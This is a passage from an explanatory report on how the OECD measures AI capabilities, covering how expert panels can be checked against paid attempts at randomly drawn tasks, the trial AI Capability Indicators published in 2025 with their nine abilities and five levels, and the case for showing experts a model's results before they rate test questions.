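Organisers could test their experts in a similar way on a smaller scale. They could ask a panel about 50 tasks, each with a limit of four weeks and USD 20,000, then draw five at random and pay teams to attempt them, at a total cost of up to USD 100,000. The draw has to be random because teams would choose tasks that looked easy. Five outcomes are too few to reveal small errors, but they can reveal large ones. For example, if the experts gave each of the five tasks an 80% chance and their figures were accurate, two or fewer successes would occur only about 6% of the time.

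### From expert ratings to capability indicators

To rely less on expert panels, the OECD planned to combine expert judgement with direct tests of AI systems from 2023. The panels had been hard to recruit and prone to disagreement, and each assessment took every expert several hours. Computer scientists were already running models on school and university tests. The OECD cites a 2020 study by Hendrycks and colleagues in which the largest version of GPT-3 averaged 44% across 57 subjects.

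The result was a set of AI Capability Indicators, which the OECD published in a trial version in June 2025. They cover nine human abilities: language, vision, creativity, problem solving, learning, critical thinking, social interaction, handling objects and controlling a robot.

Each ability has a scale of five levels, with full human equivalence at the top. Each level describes what AI systems can do accurately and consistently, and experts use benchmarks and other published evidence to place current systems on the scale. The OECD rated the AI of the time at Level 2 or 3 on every scale. More than 50 experts worked on the indicators over five years.

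The indicators describe existing systems rather than a hypothetical project, and CADE's *OECD releases framework to evaluate AI capabilities against human skills* notes that they don't aim to predict technological developments. This avoids arguments about budgets and deadlines, and anyone who doubts a rating can look up the evidence. But the indicators don't show what a company could build if it tried.

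The old dispute about narrow and general systems also applies to the nine ratings in the OECD's *From PISA to AI*, because no existing system matches all of them. The report explains that language models earned Level 3 for language, while systems like AlphaZero, a Google program that plays board games, earned Level 3 for creativity. In problem solving, traditional rule-based programs reached Level 2 and language models only Level 1. To judge whether one system could do a job that needs both language and problem solving, a reader has to look at the ratings for each type of system.

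Direct evidence goes out of date as quickly as expert opinion. The OECD finalised its ratings in November 2024, seven months before it published them, and they leave out nearly all reasoning models. It planned an update for early 2026, and its *Call for evidence, connections and collaboration opportunities* lists keeping the indicators current as one of the project's two priorities for that year.

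The OECD still wants experts to choose and interpret the direct tests, and to assess abilities that have few good tests, such as social interaction and physical dexterity. Researchers may also neglect a task because it seems unprofitable or hopelessly difficult, and then only experts can judge how far AI is from doing it. CADE lists formal expert surveys and new benchmark tests among its next steps.

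The OECD found that experts give their most dependable ratings in areas that AI researchers have studied heavily, such as reading. These areas also have the most direct tests. Under this plan, the OECD would therefore rely on experts most in neglected areas, as numeracy was in 2021, where they have done worst.

Showing experts how existing models perform on the test before they answer might help. In 2022 the OECD asked experts about every science question without such results, although GPT-3.5 could already answer most of them. Organisers could instead run the best available model first and ask experts only about the questions it fails. The experts would identify the kind of mistake it made and judge whether a team with a year and USD 1 million could correct it. They would then spend their time on the questions that testing a model without further development can't settle.
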